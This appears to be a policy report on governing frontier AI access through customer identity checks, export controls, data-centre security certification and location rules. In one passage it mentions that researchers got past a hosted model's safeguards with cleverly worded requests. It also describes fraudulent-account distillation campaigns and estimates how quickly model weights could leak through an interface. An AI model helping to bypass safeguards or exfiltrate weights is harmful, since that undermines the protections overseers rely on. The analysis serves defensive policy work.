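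Few customers would notice the scheme. Training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had cost an estimated $50 million, and a customer who spends that much normally negotiates with a sales team. Most other users would stay far below the threshold. Egan and Heim also expected companies to have their ownership information ready because banks already ask for it. They hoped a new US rule requiring companies to report their beneficial owners would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States.

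Ansari considers know-your-customer (KYC) checks technically straightforward for one provider but sees coordination between providers as the main challenge, since a customer can split its computing among them. Banks faced similar evasion when they had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day and customers began making smaller ones. Egan and Heim suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. American antitrust law may still limit what competitors can share.

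The scheme was designed for training and left the use of finished models for later work. That omission matters more now because a model can often do better by using more computing on each answer. According to Goemans and colleagues, smaller models can partly make up for less training this way. A customer could therefore obtain a dangerous capability without renting enough computing to cross a training threshold.

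Commerce's January 2024 proposal covered far more people with simpler checks. It would have required every American IaaS provider to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners before opening an account. The provider could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because verifying them would be too burdensome. American resellers would have had the same duties, and American providers would have had to impose them on their foreign resellers.

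The Bureau of Industry and Security also proposed rules for failed identity checks. A provider would need a policy on when to refuse, monitor or close an account, and a way to help legitimate customers who could not prove their identity. It would also report to the Commerce Department each year how often verification had failed and how many accounts it had refused. Providers with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

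The proposal had two large gaps. Providers did not have to verify Americans, so a foreigner could avoid the check by posing as one unless the provider discovered the lie through "reasonable due diligence". The definition of IaaS also required that customers be able to run software of their choosing. Somebody who only sends questions to a finished model doesn't do that, so the proposal would probably not have covered most hosted AI services.

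Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide mainly because officials did not know how many companies resell cloud computing. The low estimate assumed 25 affected providers. The high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although Commerce thought most of them probably did not sell IaaS. It expected an average check to take an employee 20 minutes, and an average firm to spend 274 hours learning the rule and setting up and starting its programme. Both estimates left out the costs to foreign resellers and any business lost to foreign competitors.

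The proposal also required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber-attacks. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of infrastructure companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would protect customers' privacy and save providers work, but a customer planning an attack would lie, though the false statement might give prosecutors an easier case to prove.

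Commerce appears never to have adopted the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump had revoked the order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, but the identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021. Ansari calls the revoked order a "functional precedent" for KYC in cloud computing. It is a precedent only for drafting such a rule, because providers never had to carry out the proposed checks.

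The third design is in force but covers only certain chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes KYC a condition for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau. The exporter must submit a description of the buyer's KYC procedures to BIS and confirm that military users, intelligence agencies and companies on the Entity List will not get remote access to the chips. The rule also requires a list of remote users, which for a data centre in China could include nearly every customer.

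A Chinese buyer that rents out computing has further duties. Unless BIS agrees, it may not give model weights trained on the chips to a user whom the exporter has not disclosed. It also may not give barred parties remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. This last condition extends the restrictions beyond the hardware to hosted AI services. If a Chinese company trained a chatbot on the chips and offered it to the public, it would have to keep out people working for the Chinese military, who could sign up with personal accounts.

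BIS calls for "rigorous" procedures but does not specify which documents a buyer must inspect. A Chinese company is responsible for the screening, and it profits from each customer it accepts. The list describes intended users at the time of the application. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certification for accuracy, using any methods it considers appropriate.

KYC conditions also appear in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says that the Trump administration has declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but has applied many of its customer checks to particular countries and projects. A data-centre company may therefore have to follow KYC terms that are not in any general regulation.

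### What AI companies do themselves

AI companies had restricted access long before the June 2026 order. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, which exclude China and Russia. A provider can easily use such a list to screen customers by location, but it is little help in determining who owns them. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from excluded countries were using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

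In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. It argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

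Limits on indirect ownership are hard to apply. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 per cent of the Dublin firm, which is below the limit. But the Beijing company controls the Singapore firm, which controls the Dublin firm, so a rule that follows control down the chain would exclude both firms. A provider has to choose a method and then find the shareholder records for every firm in the chain.

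Anthropic may also ask individual users who want certain capabilities to show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. An outside company, Persona, compares the selfie with the document. The check can fail for innocent reasons, such as a blurry photo or an expired document, and Anthropic allows several attempts, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A successful check shows that a real person held a matching document that day, but not who uses the account afterwards. It often will not establish nationality either, because Anthropic accepts driving licences.

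For the riskiest capabilities, companies vet organisations instead of individuals. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has its own vetted programme, Daybreak. Glasswing had about 160 members in June 2026, few enough for staff to investigate each one's business, ownership and plans. Members are responsible for checking their own employees. Vetting can still go wrong over ownership, as the dispute about SK Telecom's parent group showed. Since June, governments have sometimes helped choose the members.

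Barred users have obtained ordinary accounts on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider that looked at each account separately might see nothing unusual. To detect such an operation, it has to look for features the accounts share, such as payment details, network addresses or question patterns. The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found and attributed, so they don't show what share of fraudulent accounts its checks catch.

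### Why a good screen produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate screen is hard to use when barred users are rare, as they are among a popular service's customers. In a hypothetical example, barred users hold 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts. The provider's screen flags 90 per cent of barred users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones, which is good by most standards.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of them held by barred users, and uses a screening test that catches 90 per cent of barred users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The test would catch 900 barred users and miss 100, but it would also flag 99,990 legitimate customers, so only 0.9 per cent of its flags would be right. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose about 111 legitimate customers for each barred one. If staff instead reviewed each flag for 20 minutes,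 the US Commerce Department's estimate for a cloud customer, they would need about 33,600 hours, or a year's work for 17 people.

The provider can reduce the number of false alarms by screening only users who ask for the riskiest capabilities. If 20,000 accounts ask for them, how well this works depends on how many of the barred users are among those accounts.

| Accounts screened | Barred users among them | Barred users caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
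|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 1,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 20,000 in the risky tier, if half the barred users apply | 500 | 450 | 195 | 70% |
| 20,000 in the risky tier, if barred users are no likelier to apply than others | 2 | About 2 | 200 | 0.9% |

In both cases the number of wrongly flagged people falls from about 100,000 to about 200, so staff could examine every flag carefully. But a flag becomes more likely to be right only if barred users seek out the risky capabilities more than other people do. For half of this screen's flags to be right, at least 1.1 per cent of applicants must be barred users.

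The provider could also run a second check on everyone the first one flags. If the second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 810 barred users and about 1,000 permitted ones, so 45 per cent of its flags would be right. But real checks often share weaknesses, and a good forged passport might pass both.

If a provider screens only the risky tier, barred users can still use everything else. In the table's second row, the provider catches 450 barred users instead of 900, and the 500 who never applied keep their ordinary accounts. This approach is reasonable if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as writing working attacks on software. It does little against distillation, because someone copying the model can learn a lot from ordinary answers. To counter distillation, the provider would do better to check customers whose combined use is unusually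 large, including groups of accounts that appear to belong together.

Egan and Heim suggested a similar division for rented computing, with a light check for all customers and a full investigation of those near the frontier threshold. Anthropic's checks are tiered in much the same way, from an ordinary account up to Project Glasswing.

### Objections to checking nationality

The simplest privacy objection is that a database of passports and faces is worth stealing. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic does not copy them and that neither company uses them to train Anthropic's models. This reduces the number of copies but requires users to trust a second company. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists templates of users' facial geometry among the data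 the company may collect. Illinois and several other jurisdictions give such biometric data special legal protection.

A provider could keep less data by recording only that a user is permitted and deleting the documents it checked. In 2024 the US Commerce Department asked whether privacy-protecting technologies could verify customers with less data, but its proposal would also have made providers keep, for two years, a description of the documents they relied on. Regulators want those records so they can later test whether a provider did the checks. A government that wants providers to collect less data has to accept weaker audits or find another way to hold providers to account.

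Privacy law may rule out some designs. Goemans and colleagues report that critics have judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with privacy regimes. Banks collect passports under the same privacy laws, so identity checks are not unlawful in themselves. But European law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from the EU or a member state, so an American KYC rule would not count. A provider following one would need another justification for checking a user in Warsaw, such as its own legitimate interests, and a regulator or court could reject it.

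Identity checks also burden people who are not on any list. Users ask AI models about illness, debt, legal trouble and politics, often under a pseudonym. Some will stop asking if they have to show a passport first, and exiles from authoritarian states have more reason than most to avoid linking their names to such questions. Requiring documents only for high-risk capabilities would avoid much of this problem, since few people need those capabilities for private matters. Providers cannot make that distinction under a rule that covers every use of a model, as the June 2026 order did.

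One objection to nationality checks is that they discriminate, because nationality is a poor guide to danger. A check would exclude an Iranian refugee in Berlin who works on hospital security, but admit a German whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited. Defenders can answer that states put pressure on their citizens abroad, and that export law has long distinguished between people by citizenship. The risk of such pressure justifies a closer look at some users in sensitive roles, but not the exclusion of everyone with the same passport. Export law shows that these distinctions are lawful in the United States, which doesn't establish that they identify dangerous users.

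Companies also tend to go further than the law requires when a mistake could bring penalties. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the US Justice Department's claims that its export-compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens. Among other things, the department said the company had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents who did not need to show them. An AI provider under similar pressure might refuse anyone whose status was unclear, which would particularly affect refugees, dual nationals and recent immigrants, since they are the most likely to have unusual documents. An appeal procedure like the one in Commerce's 2024 proposal helps only if someone with the authority to restore access reads the complaint, and with 100,000 false alarms that would be a large operation.

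## What does security certification require, and of whom?

Screening every user of a popular service can produce a hundred thousand false alarms. A government can avoid some of that work by checking organisations instead. A data centre, cloud company or business customer that proves it is secure can receive chips or model weights without a new application each time. Suppliers save time, and officials get regular reports and a right to inspect.

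The checks target outsiders who might steal a model's weights, buyers who might pass chips on to a forbidden user, and employees who might help with either. They do little about an approved user who asks a hosted model to help with a crime, because that user doesn't need to break in. Know-how is also hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research nonprofit RAND, points out that the ideas behind a model are in source code, documents and people's heads, and that an engineer can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

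### The data-centre programme of 2024

BIS's validated end-user programme originally served companies in China and India, many of them in the chip industry. BIS extended it to data centres in October 2024, with a rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule was open to data centres in any country that needed a licence for advanced AI chips, except countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre could apply itself, or an exporter could apply on its behalf. The application had to describe:

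- the company's owners, and its dealings with governments, armed forces and restricted companies
- its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it from naming them
- the physical and digital security of each site
- how it vetted staff, logged activity and responded to incidents
- how much computing each intended use required
- how it kept Chinese equipment and vendors out of its supply chain.

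Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application and could visit the site before deciding. They also considered whether the host country's government had given the US government assurances about safe use of the technology. A well-run company could therefore be held up because its own government had not given those assurances.

An approved data centre received a letter listing what it could import and on what conditions. Every six months it had to report its stock of controlled items, when they had arrived, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was using that power for. It had to let American officials inspect its records on site. It could move chips within the country only to its other approved locations, and needed separate permission to send them abroad.

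Half-yearly reports are a slow way to detect diversion. If a batch of chips disappeared in early January, the loss might not appear in a report until mid-July, unless inspectors visited or the company disclosed it sooner.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an approval, and the rule listed no breach that BIS had to prove first. Three Chinese facilities lost their approvals under the older part of the programme at the end of 2025. A company that BIS turned down was in a better position, because the refusal created no new licence requirement and did not stop the company from getting ordinary licences. Even so, BIS expected only ten applications.

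### The standards in the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the 2024 rule, applicants mostly had to describe their security. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced but did not formally repeal until November 2026, set the security requirements they had to meet and split the programme in two. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of its eighteen closest partners could seek "universal" status, which covered data centres in many countries. Other companies could seek "national" status if their government had an arrangement with Washington.

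BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* based the digital standards on FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls that the US government then used for cloud services sold to its agencies, and added nine more controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The physical standards barred windows in a data centre's server core and required either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

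The weights of models above the rule's training threshold had to be kept on devices that no other organisation used. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, that interface had to be limited to defined functions, such as answering questions.

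Suppose a model's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3's. A thief would need a steady flow of about 90 kilobytes a second to remove them within the test's six months. One customer who receives 100 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, gets 0.4 kilobytes a second and would need more than a century to receive that much data. But 250 such customers would together receive more than 90 kilobytes a second, so almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow interface.

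The personnel standards covered everyone with unescorted access. The company had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, or for a party on the Entity List. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those countries needed extra vetting. The test was based on employment history and continuing ties, which are better evidence of divided loyalty than citizenship, though a recruited spy with a clean record would pass. The company also needed a programme for detecting insider threats.

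Under the supply-chain standards, a company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. It had to track shipments, inspect them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. When chips reached the end of their life, it had to dispose of them in a way that others could verify.

BIS also looked for foreign influence over the company itself. It forbade research agreements and other joint activities with the military of an arms-embargoed country. Companies also had to report investments from those countries. Companies listed in the United States or a close partner country were exempt from reporting stakes below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. A company worth $2 trillion would have had to report a Chinese fund's $1 million holding, which is 0.00005 per cent of its shares.

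A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and could be refused future licences. The standards were not enforced, so there is no record of how many data centres could have met them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) developed the most widely used scale for the security of model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each method. It assigned each defence to the lowest security level that requires it, and every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

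| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
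| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. Guards and windowless walls at a data centre are little use if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine elsewhere.

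The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures in level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A government that wanted to make level 4 a licence condition would have to write its own tests.

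A data centre could probably have met the Diffusion Rule's security requirements without reaching RAND's level 4. RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of many measures in that level. BIS's guidelines required controls equivalent to FedRAMP High and limits on data leaving the facility, but did not mention confidential computing or four independent layers of security.

### Where the leading developers stand

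Security assessments reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). On this evidence, both can stop most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

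The ratings are uncertain. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its report. Anthropic also objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that no frontier developer was secure enough against these attackers.

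Constantin (2026) reports that both companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to improve their defences against state espionage.

The ratings show a weakness in certifying only foreign facilities. Under the Diffusion Rule, a data centre in Warsaw would have needed guards, vetted staff and an annual assessment before it could hold an American model's weights. The developer's own offices and servers in California needed no such approval, because keeping weights in the United States is not an export. If the California copy was easier to steal, a Chinese intelligence service could have targeted it instead.

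### What the higher levels cost

RAND does not estimate what each of its security levels would cost, but says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. Much of the burden is lost convenience and speed. Experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. Rosen expects isolating systems and restricting staff access would slow the development of new models.

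The most detailed plan for level 5 is a first draft from a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from the leading developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in enclosures on a network with no outside connections. Each enclosure would be in a single building, and any large transfer between buildings would go on encrypted physical media. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which developers may want to do when no single site has enough power.

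Some of these measures take years to prepare. Facilities must meet standards based on those for the rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, and chip designers must add security features that current AI chips lack. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

The bigger difficulty is that the public must be able to reach a hosted AI service. Thiergart and colleagues designed their isolated network for developing, training and internally using a model. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 not yet achievable and called for more research on how to serve customers at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build level 5 facilities for running finished models by using proven technology, including data diodes, which let information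 pass in only one direction. But the facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government that required level 5 for every frontier model today would come close to banning public access.

Level 4 is a more realistic requirement for a public service, though the leading developers still appear to fall short of it. Developers could also use different levels for different models. For example, they could keep a new model that does research inside the company in an isolated facility, while offering the public an older, less dangerous one.

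### Who can certify?

A government agency can compare an applicant's owners and staff with intelligence that no private assessor has. Unlike a private assessor, it can also refuse approval without losing a client. Its main limitation is staff. A committee of four departments can manage ten applications, but inspecting every data centre and business customer that handles a frontier model would need a much larger organisation. American inspectors working abroad also need the cooperation of foreign governments.

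Accredited assessors can handle more cases. The Diffusion Rule allowed only firms that had already completed a FedRAMP High certification of a cloud provider to act as assessors, which ensured experience but reduced the number available. The company being assessed normally pays the assessor, so an assessor who is too strict may lose business. The government can counter this by checking a sample of the assessments itself and withdrawing accreditation from careless assessors.

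A rule that relies on another body's certificate also has to be updated when that certificate changes. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, explains that under FedRAMP's rules for 2026 the label "High" no longer names a certification baseline. FedRAMP now certifies a service, and each federal agency decides separately whether to use it. In August 2026, three months before the repeal, BIS's guidelines still referred to FedRAMP High. They also cited the underlying catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is a more stable reference for a regulator.

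The third option is for the provider to certify itself. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's rules for secure facilities by letting the company's chief security officer, or a site security manager, act as the accreditor. These people know the systems best and can respond quickly, but they work for executives who want to release models on time. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for level 5 without government help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers could do much more about security and "should frankly be required to".

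Combining the three makes sense because they are good at different things. The provider can monitor its systems every day, an assessor can test them every year, and the government can examine ownership, vet staff in the most sensitive roles and simulate an attack by a foreign state. The Diffusion Rule had much of this structure, but relied on companies to vet their own staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further, proposing a national effort to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. Nevo led RAND's work on the levels, which gives the proposal weight but also means he is arguing for his own framework.

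### A large cloud company and a smaller allied one

Many certification costs are similar regardless of how many chips a company has. Every company needs a security plan, an export-compliance programme and an annual assessment. If these cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a cloud company with 500,000 advanced chips would pay $20 per chip, while a Polish company with 5,000 would pay $2,000. The smaller company would probably spend less in total, but its cost per chip would still be higher unless it spent no more than a hundredth of what the larger one did.

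BIS published no comparable estimate in 2024. Its rule gives a figure of 29.4 minutes per application, which covers only submitting the form, not building the perimeter fence or hiring the guards.

A large American cloud company has other advantages. If it sells to federal agencies, it has already been through a FedRAMP assessment and can reuse much of the evidence. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could also have used one universal approval in many countries. Because Poland was outside the rule's top tier, the Polish company could have sought only national status, and only after the Polish and US governments had reached an arrangement. It would also have had to give a foreign government a list of its customers, who might have preferred a competitor without that requirement.

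A smaller company can reduce its costs by renting space in a data centre that somebody else has secured. It would still need its own devices for controlled weights, because the Diffusion Rule did not allow organisations to share these devices, and it would remain responsible for its own staff and customers. If it only wants to use a model, it can avoid most of these costs by buying a hosted service, but it then depends on a large provider.

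Governments could narrow the gap without lowering the standard by accepting equivalent assessments from allied countries, so that a European company didn't have to hire an American assessor, or by letting several small companies share the cost of one secure site. They could also require less of a company that holds only a few chips and no frontier weights, since a thief would gain less from it.

### Does a secure facility make a hosted model's safeguards stronger?

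In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by sending requests to the model, as any customer could. Hosting it in a certified facility would not have stopped them, because locks, guards and encrypted storage do not affect how a model responds to a cleverly worded request.

RAND's 2024 study excluded the misuse of legitimate access. BIS's guidelines expressly allowed certified companies to offer access to models over the internet. Under the guidelines, this would change only if the same restrictions applied to computing in the United States. The guidelines also let developers publish their weights, after which no facility could protect them.

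Misuse through ordinary access is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. The culprits used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Fable or Mythos.

Facility security supports a model's safeguards in a few ways. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without its classifiers, so even good safeguards on the hosted version offer little protection if the weights are easy to steal. Access controls also make it harder for an insider to switch the classifiers off. BIS's guidelines required companies to log how people used their systems, which would help investigators after an incident. RAND's level 3 includes blocking suspicious queries and limiting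 how many a customer can send, mainly to stop people from stealing or copying a model.

Some security measures could make misuse harder to notice. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in level 4, protects the weights from the cloud company's staff, but may leave only the developer able to examine users' queries.

Safeguards need separate testing by people who try to break them, and an assessor who inspects data centres may have no experience of this. An annual certificate is a poor format for these tests because a result can become outdated as soon as somebody discovers a new bypass or the developer changes a classifier. The American and British governments both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the model still had the gap that Amazon found.

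The two kinds of security can also conflict. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. But fewer testers have fewer chances to find a weakness in the safeguards before the public does.

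## What do rules on cloud regions and data-centre location do?

Location rules restrict where a data centre may be or whom it may serve, whereas a security certificate is evidence that a company guards its site well. Four location rules are easy to confuse because they can all apply to the same data centre.

| What the rule restricts | Example | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips may be installed | The November 2026 licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia | Companies that want to build a data centre there |
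| Where weights may be stored | The AI Diffusion Rule's ban on keeping controlled weights in China under a licence exception | Companies that want to hold a copy of the model |
| From which region a service may be supplied | A European agency's demand that European data centres answer its queries | Providers that would otherwise answer from elsewhere |
| Where the customer or its parent company is based | Anthropic's ban on companies that Chinese firms majority-own | Customers, wherever the computers are |

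Rules on chips, model weights and supply regions restrict computers and files, so restricting the user takes a rule about the customer or its parent company. American export controls have covered chips, weights and customers. Supply-region rules come mostly from governments and businesses that want sensitive data processed in their own country, as in some allies' sovereign-cloud policies. Choosing a region protects a customer's data, but the customer can still lose access to a model, as Amazon Bedrock's customers did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

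### A Shanghai company in Frankfurt

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 5,000 advanced chips in a Frankfurt data centre to train a language model. Its engineers can upload the data, start the training and monitor it from Shanghai. A signal in optical fibre could make the round trip of about 18,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Real connections are slower, but the delay hardly matters to a training run that lasts for weeks.

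A company can train a model on chips in Germany, a close US ally, and keep the finished weights there while its customers in China send the model questions and receive answers. This would satisfy even a rule that the service must be supplied from Europe. To stop the company, a government needs a rule about who the customer is.

Keeping the chips in Frankfurt still has some value. German courts and inspectors can reach the site, and the operator can cut the company off at any time. Nobody in Germany or the United States could do that if the chips were in Shanghai. But someone has to know who the company is and decide to cut it off.

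The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this limitation when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. It said that controlling where weights and large chip clusters are located would allow "continued global access" to the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces.

### The Diffusion Rule's shares and caps

Under the unenforced Diffusion Rule, cloud companies from the United States and its eighteen closest partners could seek "universal" approval to build data centres in many countries. BIS set three limits on an approved company, each a share of the AI computing power that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

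- at most 25 per cent outside the United States and the eighteen partners
- at most 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for companies headquartered in the United States, at most 50 per cent outside the United States.

An American company with 400,000 identical chips would have had to keep at least 200,000 at home. It could have put up to 100,000 (25 per cent) outside the partner group, but no more than 28,000 (7 per cent) in any one country there, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. The remaining 100,000 could have gone to partner countries such as Germany and Japan. A German company with the same number of chips would have faced the same 25 and 7 per cent limits, but would not have had to keep half its chips in Germany or the United States.

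BIS intended to count processing performance rather than the number of chips. If half of the American company's 400,000 chips were twice as fast as the rest, its fleet would equal 600,000 of the slower chips. Seven per cent of that is 42,000 slower chips or 21,000 faster ones. The company could therefore have placed more than a tenth of its chips in Poland, which was outside the partner group, by sending only slower ones.

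The share limits favoured companies that were already large. To install 100,000 chips in Poland, a company would have needed about 1.43 million of the same kind worldwide. The limits also tied growth outside the United States and partner countries to growth inside them, because a company had to have three chips in those countries for every one elsewhere.

Companies without universal approval could get chips into a country like Poland in other ways, within limits that BIS set in units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure.

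| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders under a licence exception | 26.9 million units per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million units per country through 2027 | 50,000 for all buyers together |
| "National" approval | 633 million units per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
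| "Universal" approval | 7 per cent of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

The quota of 790 million units mainly limited buyers who had not met the security standards, and BIS said it would encourage them to seek approval. Chips belonging to a nationally approved company did not count towards the quota, and several such companies could operate in the same country. By 2027, one of them could have had more than six times Poland's whole quota. The quota therefore did not limit the total number of chips in a country, although press summaries often called it a country cap.

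BIS set the limits for nationally approved companies by estimating how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then allowing clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind. A Polish company could therefore have built a strong model, but probably not one at the frontier.

The rule also covered model weights produced in the United States that might be exported. For example, an American cloud company might train a model above the rule's threshold for the US subsidiary of an Indian group. No chip would leave the country and the customer would be an American company, but the subsidiary could send the weights to its Indian parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such cases as a red flag and ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

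Nobody found out how well the caps would work. Freshfields noted in January 2025 that it was unclear how BIS would divide the caps among permitted exports.

A later rule for China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, also sets a percentage limit, but bases it on sales. A supplier may ship to China and Macau no more than 50 per cent of the amount of the same product that it ships for use in the United States. A supplier that sold 400,000 chips to American users could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The limit protects American buyers' supply and restricts the volume going to China, but does not determine where in China the chips are installed.

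### Following the parent company

Location limits are easy to avoid if a company can buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. When it wrote the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had done so. Since November 2023, BIS has addressed this by considering where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going.

The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this test on 31 May 2026. Under it, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips to any company if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. This applies wherever the company operates.

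For example, a group in Shanghai might own a holding company in Singapore, which owns a data-centre company in Malaysia. A supplier would need a licence to provide chips to the Malaysian company, even if all the company's staff and customers were Malaysian, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai would pass the headquarters test, but its supplier would still need a licence because the chips would go to China.

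The guidance does not define "headquartered" or explain how to treat a company that moves its head office from Shanghai to Singapore while its founders and engineers stay behind. It also did not require genuine operators of existing data centres to stop using or servicing their chips, as long as they otherwise followed the regulations. This applied until BIS gave further notice.

The headquarters test applied to whoever received the chips, not to whoever rented them. A data centre owned by a Malaysian family could buy the chips and rent all of them to the group in Shanghai. US export controls did not bar this before November 2026, as Wiley notes.

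### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and it means BIS officials will have to interpret a text that others wrote. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but it covers ordinary AI chips such as the H100.

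The remote-access control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule applies to data centres "wherever located" if the customer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The rule is meant to reach customers such as a Shanghai company renting chips in Frankfurt. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the control as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

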